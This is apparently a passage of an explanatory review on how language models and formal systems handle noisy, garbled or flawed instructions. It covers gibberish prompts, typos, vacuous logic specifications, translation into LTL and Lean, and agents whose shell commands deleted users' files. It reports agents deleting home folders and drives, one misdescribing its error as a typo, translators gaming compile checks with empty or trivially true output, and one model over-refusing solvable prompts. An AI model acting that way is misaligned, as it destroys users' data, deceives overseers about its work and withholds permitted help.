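| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.4% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.03% |

Most models usually gave a short reply. GPT-OSS-20B's median, for example, was a little over 300 tokens. The percentages depend heavily on how the strings are generated. Nemotron-Nano's share of runaway outputs rose from 0.9% to 54.5% when Eshra and colleagues built the strings from its own vocabulary instead of a small Qwen model's. They warn against reading the figures as rates in ordinary use. Claude's figure needs a further qualification, because a safety filter blocked 73% of the strings in the initial random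 sample.

Eshra and colleagues estimated in stages how often a string leads Claude to write 20,000 tokens, because measuring such a rare event directly would take many thousands of trials. One tenth of the strings led Claude to write at least 878 tokens. Of those, a tenth led to at least 1,719, and of those, a tenth led to at least 8,118. About a third of that last group reached 20,000, which gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.0335%. In four cases they also sampled directly, and the two methods agreed, but they did not check the staged method on events as rare as Claude's.

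The long outputs often contained the right decision. In one, Nemotron-Nano wrote "I should ask for clarification", added that the user might expect an answer anyway, and continued with 19,498 tokens of analysis. Qwen3.5-9B drafted a polite request to send the message again, labelled it final, and kept revising it until the model reached the limit. Mistral wrote both sides of an invented conversation about the history of the United States. Eshra and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the patterns, so the examples don't show how common each pattern is.

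Outputs that fail to stop tend to run to whatever limit the operator has set. DeepSeek's model reached 20,000 tokens for 16% of the strings, and when the researchers raised the limit to 100,000, it still reached the limit for 11.5%. A low limit therefore saves a lot of money, though it doesn't produce a useful reply. In nearly every GPT-5.4 run that reached the limit, hidden reasoning used up all the tokens, so the user would have received no text.

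### Text that only a model can read

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, found 20-token strings that look like gibberish to a person but make a language model write a sentence the researchers had chosen. One string that included "Wikipedia", "ranked" and "Ball" made Vicuna, an open model, state that Marouane Chamakh is a former professional footballer. The researchers tested four versions of Vicuna and Llama 2 and found a working string for 30% to 71% of sentences from Wikipedia, depending on the model.

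When Cherepanova and Zou removed a single token, fewer than 20% of the strings still worked, and fewer than 3% worked after they removed the punctuation. Accidental damage is therefore much more likely to break such a string than to create one. Llama 2 called one string that failed a cryptic message and offered an interpretation, although nobody had told it to expect riddles. Claude Code did this only after Leak's introduction, but one reply from each model is weak evidence of progress.

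Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether models can also draw information from unreadable text. They replaced short passages with strings that look like noise and asked models ordinary questions about the passages. Some passages were about things that don't exist, so a model could not answer from memory, and others were 100 easy arithmetic problems. For comparison, they also shuffled the words of the original passages and inserted stray symbols.

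The following averages are for five models that played no part in selecting the strings.

| Version of the passage | Invented facts | Easy arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 98% | 88% |
| Unreadable string | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled words with stray symbols | 54% | 27% |

To see which tokens the models relied on, Duan and colleagues deleted one token at a time and measured how much the model's final internal state changed. Deleting a token from the original passage usually changed it more than deleting any other token. The question also helped, because as the model read it, the internal representation of the unreadable passage moved closer to that of the plain one. Duan and colleagues conclude that models pick out the keywords, ignore much of the noise and use the context to work out how the words fit together.

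The result is less mysterious because the strings were partly meaningful. The unreadable version of a problem about starfish still contains "starfish", "seastar", "arms" and the numbers 7, 5 and 14, scattered among "algebra", "dinner" and fragments of code. When Duan and colleagues excluded the original words, the strings worked considerably less well. A patient person could probably guess what some of the strings mean too.

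Training on unreadable instructions worked nearly as well as training on readable ones. Duan and colleagues trained three models on 1,000 instructions in unreadable form, each paired with its normal answer, and compared them with the same models trained on readable instructions. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the answers of the models trained on unreadable text in 47% to 52% of comparisons. On a separate set of tests, Llama-3-70B scored 76.0% after training on readable instructions, 74.8% on unreadable ones and 62.7% on random tokens.

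A dog walking on a keyboard is very unlikely to type a string with many keywords, but a damaged file or failed text conversion may leave many of them intact. A model may then answer from those keywords without mentioning the damage. This is convenient when only filler is missing, but the model may get an instruction backwards if the damage removes "do not" from "do not delete the backups".

### Irrelevant system prompts

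Developers usually place instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of the user's message. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that text has nothing to do with the question. Their prompts described subjects such as a persona, a ritual or a tone of voice. The prompts avoided the task's vocabulary but still required the model to answer. The researchers selected the most effective prompts from dozens of candidates and tested four models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on seven sets of questions that included mathematics, medicine and murder mysteries.

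The largest model, Qwen3.5-27B, averaged 73.2% with irrelevant prompts, 68.0% with prompts that another program had optimised for each test, and 60.1% with the best of seven general-purpose prompts, such as an instruction to reason step by step. The two smallest models did no better with irrelevant prompts than with the best general-purpose prompt.

Irrelevant prompts could also push answers in a chosen direction. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, prompts with a theme of coming first led Qwen3.5-27B to choose option A 99.7% of the time, compared with 92.2% when the prompt told it to choose A. Irrelevant prompts worked badly for other targets, such as getting the same model to answer arithmetic problems with a prime number. It did so on 65.7% of problems when told to, but on only 15.4% with an irrelevant prompt.

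Batorski and colleagues then replaced most of the text with gibberish, leaving just enough English to specify the answer format. They tested this only on GPQA, where Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2%, about the same as with a readable irrelevant prompt (54.4%). The two smallest models scored roughly three points lower than with readable prompts. Gibberish was much less effective at steering answers, with Qwen3.5-27B choosing option A only 56.7% of the time.

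It is hard to know how much of the gain in accuracy comes from the irrelevant words. Batorski and colleagues report no scores for an empty system prompt, so the comparison can't show which prompts help and which hurt. With the general-purpose prompts, Qwen3.5-27B scored only 18% to 34% on competition mathematics problems, which looks low for a model of its size and date. If the scoring program missed many correct answers because they were cut off or in the wrong format, a prompt that produced short, direct answers would seem to improve reasoning. Batorski and colleagues cite researchers who argue that rigid answer matching exaggerates how sensitive models are to prompts.

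The figures also describe the best irrelevant prompts that a search could find, not typical ones. A prompt selected for one task can harm performance on another. OLMo-3-7B solved 89.7% of grade-school mathematics problems with an irrelevant prompt selected for that test, but 14.2% with one selected for medical questions, perhaps because the medical test required a letter as the answer and the mathematics test required a number. A developer who reuses an old system prompt for a new task could run into the same problem, even if the prompt is meaningful.

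### A stray sentence in a sound question

Noise often takes up only part of a prompt. For example, in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added remarks to mathematics problems, including one that cats sleep for most of their lives. According to the abstract, the cats sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but the effect in the detailed results is much smaller. The error rate of DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, did not change, and that of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs rose by a factor of 1.24.

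The other two additions had larger effects on R1. Advice to save a fifth of one's earnings multiplied its error rate by 1.7, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" doubled it. That question is relevant to the problem, though, because it hints at a wrong answer. In one example, R1 ran into contradictions in a triangle problem and settled on 175 because of the hint.

Rajeev and colleagues also report that the three additions together tripled R1's error rate from 1.5% to 4.5%, or from about three errors to about ten on 225 problems. The combined figure counts a problem as wrong if any of the three additions led to an error, so the model had three chances to fail. Even if the added sentences had no effect, three independent attempts with a 1.5% error rate would produce at least one error about 4.4% of the time. Chance probably explains less of the increase than this calculation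 suggests, because errors tend to recur on the same hard problems, but the tripling overstates the effect of any one sentence.

An automated search found the added text by looking for text that made a related model fail, so the study tests something closer to an attack than to an accident. The added text also made answers longer. Output more than doubled in length in 16.2% of cases for R1 and 9.9% for OpenAI's o1. Users who are charged by output length may therefore pay more even when the answer is right.

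Irrelevant clauses have lowered accuracy more in other tests. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues, in which adding an irrelevant clause to a grade-school math problem lowered accuracy by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as evidence that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning.

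Padding affects more recent models less. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gave models worked reasoning with superfluous steps inserted. The added steps changed the accuracy of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and two Claude 4.5 models by no more than one percentage point, but lowered that of the older GPT-4o-mini from 100% to 96%. The padding was in the reasoning rather than the question, so this finding doesn't directly answer the result about cats.

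Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, scrambled competition mathematics problems in 13 ways and gave models the rule for undoing each one. In one version, the words of two problems alternated and the model had to solve only the first, so half of the text was noise. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected, whereas open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the scrambled prompts. This was too cautious, since the prompts included the decoding rule, but the same habit could be valuable in an agent about to act on a garbled instruction.

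### Typing errors

Most noise in typed prompts is much milder than meaningless text. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) imitated ordinary mistyping by replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, adding or dropping letters, and swapping letters typed by different hands. In most of the languages that volunteers judged, they found these errors more natural than purely random ones. The researchers tested 18 open models in 12 languages, with typing errors in up to 70% of the words.

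The effect of the errors depended on the task. With errors in a tenth of the words, the average score of the Qwen models on a reading test fell from just over 50% to about 45%, but they judged whether one sentence follows from another almost as well as they did without errors. On mathematics problems, their accuracy fell from about 40% to about 27% at the highest error rate. Larger models tended to lose less; for example, the smallest of Google's Gemma models lost 9.9% of its score and the largest lost 3.7%. The models also handled realistic errors better than random ones, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the models' training data contained similar mistakes.

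*LANTERN* (2026) reports a similar decline for small open models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but no clear trend on GPQA. The paper's explanation is that GPQA's difficulty overshadows the typing errors. A simpler possibility is that small models score too low on GPQA to drop much further. In the tests by Batorski and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B scored between 24% and 40% on GPQA depending on the prompt, and guessing among four options gives 25%.

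Zhao and colleagues put errors only in the questions, so their results show how well a model reads text with errors but not how well it follows instructions with errors. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) reports that, across six models and three language pairs, errors in the instructions mainly made the models worse at following instructions, while the quality of the translations held up.

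Zhao and colleagues also left every number unchanged, whether in digits or in words, because changing one would change the correct answer. That makes sense for a test of reading, but it leaves out mistyped numbers, which are harder to detect than misspelt words.

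## Formal specifications that are contradictory or trivially satisfied

Engineers sometimes write an objective in logic because it must not be misinterpreted. A parser for logical formulas rejects random keystrokes and missing brackets, and every formula it accepts has one exact meaning. But a well-formed formula can still require something impossible, or require nothing at all. In logic, unlike in English, both flaws have exact definitions, so software can search for them.

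### Always and eventually

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about behaviour over time. Its best-known version, linear temporal logic (LTL), treats a run of a system as an endless sequence of moments. A basic statement, such as "the door is open", is true or false at each moment. The operator G, read "always", means that what follows is true now and at every later moment. F, read "eventually", means that it is true now or at some later moment. A standard example is

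G(request → F grant)

or "always, if someone makes a request, a grant eventually follows". Logicians count an if-then statement as false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false, so a moment without a request can never break this rule.

The formula removes an ambiguity in the English. *LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis et al., 2026) lists three readings of "every request is followed by a grant", in which the grant must come at the same moment, at the next one, or at some later time. The formula allows a grant at any of these times and sets no deadline, so a lift that eventually arrives complies, however long the delay.

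### Impossible, defeatable and empty objectives

A specification is unsatisfiable if no behaviour can meet it. *Unsynthesizable Cores* (Raman and Kress-Gazit, 2014) gives the example of a robot that must patrol rooms with no route between them. The robot fails no matter what the people around it do or which doors are open.

A specification is unrealisable if the environment can always prevent the robot from satisfying it, even if the robot could succeed when the environment happens not to interfere. Raman and Kress-Gazit describe a robot that must keep returning to a goal but must stay out of a room on the way there while it senses a person. The robot can follow both rules if the person sometimes leaves. But the specification allows the person to stay forever, and then the robot can wander around the nearer rooms indefinitely without breaking a safety rule or reaching the goal.

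A system meets a conditional specification vacuously if the condition never arises. For example, a hotel robot with the objective "always, if a guest asks for towels, eventually deliver them" meets it in a closed hotel, where no one asks. If "asks" means that the robot has registered the request, the robot also meets the objective in a full hotel with its microphone unplugged. This defect is easier to miss than the other two because the check passes.

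### A robot that succeeds by standing in the way

Vacuity is more serious when the system can bring it about. In reactive synthesis, software builds a controller directly from a specification. Few tasks are possible in every conceivable environment, so engineers usually write

assumptions → guarantees

where the assumptions describe how the environment behaves and the guarantees describe what the system must achieve. Many tools accept only a restricted version of this form, called GR(1), because synthesis is much faster for it. By the rule for if-then statements, a controller meets the whole specification whenever an assumption turns out to be false.

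*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives the example of a maze with two rows and three columns. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so a robot can change rows only in the middle column. One robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. It shares the maze with a second robot that the controller does not command, and the specification assumes that this second robot keeps visiting the lower left and upper right corners. Without that assumption, the task would be unrealisable because the second robot could stay in the middle forever.

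A sensible controller waits for the other robot to pass and then crosses. The controller produced by the synthesis tool Slugs also waited until the other robot had moved to the upper row, but then drove its own robot to the lower left corner and kept it there permanently. The other robot could no longer reach that corner, which made the assumption false. The specification therefore held, even though the controlled robot never visited either of its targets again. If the other robot did not set off at once, the controller parked its robot in the middle passage instead, with the same effect.

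The outcome resembles what happened when the gym-booking agent cancelled another customer's reservation, but Slugs was not trained on data. Anyone who knows that an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false can find the loophole in the formula.

Majumdar and colleagues close this loophole by requiring that, at every point in a run, the environment still has some way to fulfil its assumptions. An ordinary LTL formula describes only what happens in a single run, so it cannot express a requirement about what could still happen. They therefore built the requirement into the synthesis algorithm, whose running time grows at the same rate as the usual method's. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) describes a weaker remedy, in which the system must keep its safety rules for at least as long as the environment keeps its own. This stops a controller from breaking a rule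 now because it can force the environment to break one later. It would not solve the problem in the maze, where the other robot has to reach certain places eventually, so no single moment shows that it has failed.

Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, looked for this loophole in 79 specifications and found that it was common. It can also arise easily. Ma'ayan and Maoz (2023), in *Using Reactive Synthesis*, followed 20 students, working in pairs, through a semester of writing specifications for robots and traffic lights. One pair assumed that an engine fault would clear at the moment the robot reached its home square. But the environment moves first in each step, so it had to clear the fault or leave it in place before the robot moved. The controller could break the assumption just by driving home. The pair fixed this by letting the fault clear one step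 later.

### How the checks work

To test whether a specification is satisfiable, a program called a solver searches for one endless run that makes every requirement true. If there is none, it can return an unsatisfiable core, a smaller set of requirements that already contradict one another. Andresel and colleagues tested their system on these three:

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Every request must be granted | G(request → F granted) |
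| Requests will not be granted | G(¬granted) |
| Some request will be made | F(request) |

The symbol ¬ means "not". The solver found the set of requirements contradictory. Without the third requirement, the first two are satisfiable because both hold if nobody ever makes a request, though most readers would probably say they already clash. A satisfiability test can therefore pass two conflicting instructions that a system could obey only if it never received a request.

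A program can find a minimal core by removing one requirement at a time and running the test again. If the remaining requirements still conflict, the removed one stays out; otherwise it goes back in. After the program has tried each requirement, removing any one of those left would end the conflict. The same procedure works for unrealisable specifications, but the test treats the task as a game against the environment and checks whether the system can always win. Raman and Kress-Gazit's robot also had to keep its camera on, but a minimal core leaves that rule out because the person in the way would defeat the robot with or without a camera. If the environment wins the game, the program can also show its winning strategy, which in this case is to keep the person sensor on all the time.

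Vacuity detection starts from a specification that a system has already passed. Suppose a model checker, a program that tests whether every possible run of a system obeys a formula, has confirmed G(request → F grant), which requires that every request is eventually granted. The program then replaces "grant" with "false", a statement that is never true, and checks again. Only a system in which requests never occur can obey the new formula. If the system still passes, the first pass was vacuous because there were no requests to grant. If it fails, the failing run contains a request, so the original rule applied to at least one run.

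*LASA* (2025), a study of language models that write properties for checking chips, cites a theorem that checking every part of a formula this way takes at most about as long as an ordinary check multiplied by the formula's length. This makes the test fast enough for routine use. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* extends the idea to specifications for which nobody has built a system yet. It counts a specification as inherently vacuous if a simpler one is equivalent to it. The test would flag the two clashing requirements that a satisfiability check alone misses, since together they are equivalent to "no requests and no grants, ever".

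### How often first attempts fail

*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes a 1997 estimate by Beer and colleagues at IBM, who checked hardware designs with temporal logic, that "typically 20%" of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design. Without an extra check for vacuity, these results would have looked like successes even to professionals. The figure is a rule of thumb from one company's experience, so it may not apply to other fields.

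Beer and colleagues wrote that vacuous passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites later studies in which users did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. Both accounts could be right. On a new design, a rule that never applies probably means someone made an error, but a company that reuses one set of rules for many products will have some rules about parts that a given product lacks.

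Unrealisable specifications are also common, at least among beginners. They made up 12% of the 599 versions that Ma’ayan and Maoz collected, and 40 of the 227 student specifications for Lego robots in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (2021). Cores often helped the students find the cause. One pair wanted cars at a junction to always get a turn eventually, and a core showed that permanent fog would prevent this. They assumed that fog always lifts eventually, but the next core showed the same problem with permanent roadworks, so they assumed that those end too. The specification was still unrealisable, because fog and roadworks could alternate. Cores became less useful as specifications grew. Another pair waited half an hour for a core that contained 14 statements from all over the file.

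AI agents' work can also pass checks vacuously. The software around an agent often treats a task as finished when a command or a set of tests succeeds. If none of the tests exercises the new feature, they pass no matter what the agent wrote. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that commercial model checkers now test for vacuity as standard, and argues that nothing equivalent exists for these completion checks. That is slightly too strong, since programmers have long had mutation testing, which inserts deliberate bugs to see whether any test fails. This works on the same principle as replacing "grant" with "false", and a developer can apply it by removing the new feature and running the tests again.

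### Translating sentences into logic

Few people can write temporal logic, so researchers have asked language models to write it. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from software documents, five times each. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested a system called Req2LTL on industrial requirements. Andresel and colleagues tried to get good translations from small models that a company can run on its own machines.

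Mathematicians face a similar task with Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement is the intended one. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had language models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. Two of the translators, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also judged whether the translations preserved the original meaning, so GPT-5.2 was partly grading its own work. In the other three studies, "correct" means that the output agrees with the requirement's meaning or with a reference formula.

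| Study | Translator | Well-formed | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb and Ochoa | Six models from 2025 | Over 99% | 63% to 83% |
| *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* | Req2LTL | 100% | 88% |
| Andresel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B with their aids | 97% | 79% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.2 with search, drafts and Lean's error messages | 87% | 58% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra, no tools | 94% | 83% |
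| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5, no tools | 96% | 83% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the systems, but every row includes well-formed formulas that were rejected. GPT-5.2 was the only judge for the two newest models, and most of its rejections of well-formed statements were mistaken. Two AI models reviewed the 54 statements it had rejected and found only four real translation errors. Nobody reviewed the statements it had accepted, and the two newest models may have seen the textbooks in training, so the figures do not establish how often these models err on new material. For the GPT-5.2 agent, by contrast, human reviewers confirmed 54 of 67 rejections as errors.

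#### A rule that permits what it should forbid

One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements allows a manual override except under two conditions. GPT-5 mini translated it roughly as "always, if automatic mode is on and neither condition is active, the override is permitted at the next moment". When either condition is active, the "if" part is false, so the formula is true even if the override is permitted when it should be forbidden. Only 17% of the translations of this requirement were correct. Across the whole test, 23 formulas could be true when their requirements were violated, and 32 omitted part of the requirement.

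The formula is satisfiable, so a solver would accept it. Vacuity detection would help if the system always permitted the override, because deleting the exceptions would then leave the verdict unchanged. A system that sometimes wrongly permitted the override and sometimes correctly refused it could pass both checks.

#### Forcing the right form

Software can force a model to follow a grammar by blocking every token that would break it. When Andresel and colleagues did this with Mistral-Nemo and included the grammar in the prompt, the share of valid formulas rose from 51.4% to 85.7%, but the share of correct ones fell from 31.4% to 27.1%. One of their benchmarks contained a garbled requirement that included the words "but if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover". They could not work out what it meant, even with the reference formula. Yet in one run their system wrote a valid formula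 for all 36 requirements, so it must have written one for this requirement too.

Satisfiability tests sometimes catch translation errors by luck. When Andresel and colleagues reworded "requests will not be granted" as "no request shall be granted", the model translated it as "no request will ever occur". That contradicted the requirement that some request will be made, so the solver reported a contradiction. Without that requirement, the mistranslation would have passed the test. When the wording was "requests are never granted", one version of the system translated each sentence correctly but joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and", which made a contradictory set satisfiable.

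Lean's error messages have a similar effect to the grammar, but help more. With those messages as its only tool, GPT-5.2 produced 203 well-formed statements, up from 54, and the number judged correct rose from 45 to 127. However, the share of well-formed statements judged correct fell from 83% to 63%, so a statement being well-formed became weaker evidence that it was correct.

Repairing a statement until it compiles can also hide an error that a person needs to see. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean. Experts found that it had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Some incorrect steps would not compile as written, so the system fixed them, despite being told to preserve the student's meaning.

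#### Three versions of one theorem

It is not always obvious which translation is faithful. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum", all of which current translation systems accept. The faithful version adds that the set is not empty. Another omits this condition and is false, because a function on an empty set has no maximum. The English sentence omits it too, so the false version is closer to the wording, even though a mathematician would mean the true one. The third version reverses the order of "there is a point" and "for every point", so it requires only that, for every point, there is some point where the function is at least as high. This holds for any function, because the two points can be the same.

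Developers can block such failures one at a time, but new ones can appear after each fix. *Beyond Correctness*, a 2026 study of software for checking whether theorems are new, found that the software's translator first produced an empty file, which compiled. After the developers ruled that out, it defined the central concept as "True". After a further fix, it wrote a correct definition but omitted the theorem. Later, it stated only half of the theorem.

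### Errors that the formula does not reveal

Without knowing what anyone wanted, software can find contradictions, unwinnable tasks, conditions that never matter and assumptions that the controller can break. It needs only the specification and, for ordinary vacuity detection, a model of the system. To find a mistranslation reliably, it also needs the sentence that the specification was translated from. The two judges that Zhang and colleagues used for the GPT-5.2 agent compared each formula with its sentence. On a random sample from another system, the judges agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases.

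Such a comparison still assumes that the sentence is right. If somebody types 61 instead of 16, the specification "always, eventually, the bedroom is at 61 degrees" accurately translates the mistyped sentence. It is satisfiable, and it is realisable if the boiler is strong enough. It also isn't vacuous, because whether the system passes depends on the temperature.

All the students in Ma'ayan and Maoz's study found bugs in specifications that had passed the checks for realisability and for breakable assumptions. One pair had written some of the robot's duties as assumptions about the environment, and neither check detected this. The students mostly found such bugs by running the controller in a simulation and watching for unwanted behaviour. This worked poorly for rare events. One pair reported problems that appeared only once in many runs, after they had assumed the specification was correct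 and built on it.

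## Literal, corrective and strict readings

A system that receives a doubtful instruction can carry it out as given, correct it first, or reject it. Suppose a home assistant hears "Turn the heating down to six" in January. A literal system sets the thermostat to 6 degrees. A corrective one guesses that the speaker said "sixteen" and sets it to 16. A strict one leaves the heating alone and replies that six is below the range it accepts. The corrective reading is best if a dishwasher drowned out the end of the word, but the literal one is best if the family is leaving for two weeks and only wants to stop the pipes from freezing.

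A literal system can't carry out an instruction that doesn't parse, so in that case it behaves like a strict one. The two policies differ on instructions that parse but look wrong. A system can be strict about form, rejecting whatever breaks its grammar, or about content, rejecting grammatical commands that would do something drastic. "Six" is grammatical but would do something drastic, so only a system that is strict about content would reject it.

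### A stray space

Command shells, the programs that run typed commands, are the standard example of literal reading. On Unix-like systems the command `rm` deletes files. Adding `-rf` makes it delete everything inside a folder without asking. GNU's *Treating / specially*, part of the manual for a widely used version of `rm`, gives the example of a user who mistakenly types

`rm -rf / tmp/junk`

The user presumably wanted to delete one folder, `/tmp/junk`. With the space, the command is still valid but has two targets. The first, `/`, is the top folder, which contains every file on the system.

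GNU's version of `rm` makes a strict exception for the top folder, which it normally refuses to delete. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to delete it, and those who do can override the refusal with an option. The commands that change the ownership and permissions of files have no such protection by default, because tradition and a technical standard require them to carry out the instruction. GNU says these commands are arguably more dangerous than `rm` when applied to the top folder, since they often work faster and so damage more files before anyone can interrupt them.

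The exception covers only the top folder. If a mistyped command names the user's home folder, which holds their documents and settings, `rm` still deletes it.

### Agents that issue faulty commands

AI agents also run shell commands. In August 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had deleted their files after they asked it for a backup. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the model was trying to remove a backup copy it had judged to be in the wrong place, but it gave `rm -rf` the path of the developer's own user folder. It then apologized and called the error a typo.

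The developer wrote that the command had wiped the entire drive. Rocky (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 backup glitched and straight-up deleted users’ folders*, points out that the screenshots show a smaller loss. Windows survived, but the deleted folder would have held documents, pictures, source code and login keys. Both reports suggest that the path's format misled the model. Windows writes the location of user folders as `C:\Users\`, but the Unix-style shell the model was using writes it as `/c/Users/`, which the model apparently took for a temporary folder. This explanation is plausible but rests on one Reddit post.

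If it is right, the model misidentified the path as leading to a temporary folder. That would make the error a mistake in Reason's sense rather than a slip, so "typo" was the wrong word, and asking the model to confirm the path would not have helped.

Other agents have made similar errors in different ways. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's own diagnosis after Claude Code deleted most of the contents of a user's Mac. The agent had run `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, and the final `~/`, which is shorthand for the home folder, is the nearest equivalent of the stray space.

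*ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* (Herter, 2026), which also relies on a Reddit post, reports that in February 2026 a script written by an OpenAI model erased a drive instead of clearing out temporary folders. The script ran in PowerShell, a Windows shell, and passed a deletion command to the older Windows command line. It used a backslash to protect some quotation marks, where PowerShell requires a different character, and the older program read the backslash as the top folder of the drive. Like a garbled spoken command, the instruction was corrupted as it passed from one program to the other.

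OpenAI investigated "a handful of reports" of GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleting files, according to a statement by Thibault Sottiaux quoted in Willison (2026). This happened most often when the user had given the agent full access to the computer, without a sandbox to limit what it could affect. The model tried to change the variable that stores the home folder's location to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

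Another deletion, later in August 2026, happened during a safety test. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the developer Sebastien Guillemot had asked Claude Fable for a script to clean up the temporary files that agents leave behind. The model began reviewing its own script, and Anthropic's software switched the work to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to 凤凰网's *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026), a Chinese news report, the test compared the script's targets with the home folder and correctly classed that folder as one the script must not delete. The final step was meant to remove the test's own temporary files, but it reused a variable that still held the path of the home folder. The agents' temporary files were not deleted, and Guillemot lost 700 gigabytes of data and a week's work.

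None of these people gave a malformed instruction. "Make a backup" is clear, and the agents seem to have understood it. The faults arose afterwards, when agents that allow for loose wording in users' requests wrote commands for an interpreter that executes exactly what is written. We can't tell from these reports how often this happens, since people rarely post about backups that worked.

### Do What I Mean

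Programmers tried to build a corrective interpreter more than half a century ago. Warren Teitelman, who worked on the programming language Lisp at the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman, remembered being appalled by an error message from another language, Fortran, which reported that the word DIMENSION was misspelled on line 70. He wondered why a computer that could detect the misspelling didn't carry on. In *History of Interlisp*, he also recalls working one night on a teletype whose sticking keys doubled letters. Any competent programmer looking on would have understood what he meant to type without knowing what the program was for. Teitelman responded by creating a feature called Do What I Mean, or DWIM, which he dates to 1970.

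When Lisp could not identify a name, DWIM searched for the closest match in a list of names suited to the context, such as functions the user often called. *Automatic Error Correction*, a chapter of the Interlisp manual, explains that closeness rose with the length of the word and fell with the number of mismatches. PRTTYPRNT was therefore closer to PRETTYPRINT than CS was to CONS, although each lacks two letters. Doubled letters and a single swap of adjacent letters did not count as mismatches. If two candidates were equally close, DWIM made no correction, so CONZ, which could be either CONS or COND, remained an error.

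The manual shows a user defining a factorial function with several typing errors. In two places the user did not press the shift key and typed 8 or 9 instead of a bracket. When the user asked for the factorial of 3, DWIM intervened five times, repaired the definition and returned the correct answer, 6.

Users could run DWIM in trusting or cautious mode. In trusting mode it made most corrections to their programs at once and reported them. In cautious mode it asked first, but usually went ahead if the user did not reply within a set time. Teitelman describes people starting a computation, going for coffee and returning to find it finished, with several corrections made. In both modes, DWIM made most corrections to commands typed for immediate execution without asking.

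The manual's defence of this policy is that "even when DWIM is wrong, no harm is done". Without DWIM, an error would have stopped the computation and the user would have had to fix it by hand. If DWIM guessed wrong, the user could interrupt it, undo the change and make the same repair. This is a good argument as long as the user notices the wrong guess and can reverse its effects. Teitelman had also built an unusually powerful undo command, which could reverse an early edit while keeping later ones. According to a footnote in the manual, an exception would be a correction that started a destructive computation before the user could interrupt, but no such incident had yet occurred.

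*DWIM*, an entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, tells of one. Teitelman had added a DWIM feature to the command interpreter at Xerox PARC, a research centre in California. The text editor there marked backup files by adding a dollar sign to their names, so a colleague who wanted to free some disk space typed

`delete *$`

where the asterisk stands for any name. There happened to be no backup files. The interpreter announced that it had found nothing matching `*$`, assumed that the user meant `delete *`, and began to delete every file on the disk. The colleague stopped it after about half a dozen. The Jargon File collects folklore and gives no date, so the details may have improved with retelling.

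In the story, the colleague's command to delete all backup files was correct. There were no backups, so the right response was to do nothing. In logic, such a vacuous pass can be a sign of a defect, but here the command was routine housekeeping. The interpreter mistakenly treated the empty result as evidence of a typing error.

The interpreter also reported its correction, as DWIM always did, but it began deleting at the same time. Reporting a correction while acting on it helps only when the action is slow or reversible. Teitelman's metric might have prevented the error, since a two-character string gives very little evidence of what the user meant to type. The Jargon File does not record how the version at Xerox PARC chose its corrections.

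Some users complained that Teitelman had written DWIM to fix his own typing errors and that it often made a mess of other people's. Some claimed that the name stood for "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine". The manual, by contrast, reports that DWIM had been very successful with perhaps fifty users and almost never made a mistaken correction. Both accounts could be true if most of those fifty users typed roughly as Teitelman did. A corrector needs a model of the errors people make, and its accuracy depends on whose errors the model is based on.

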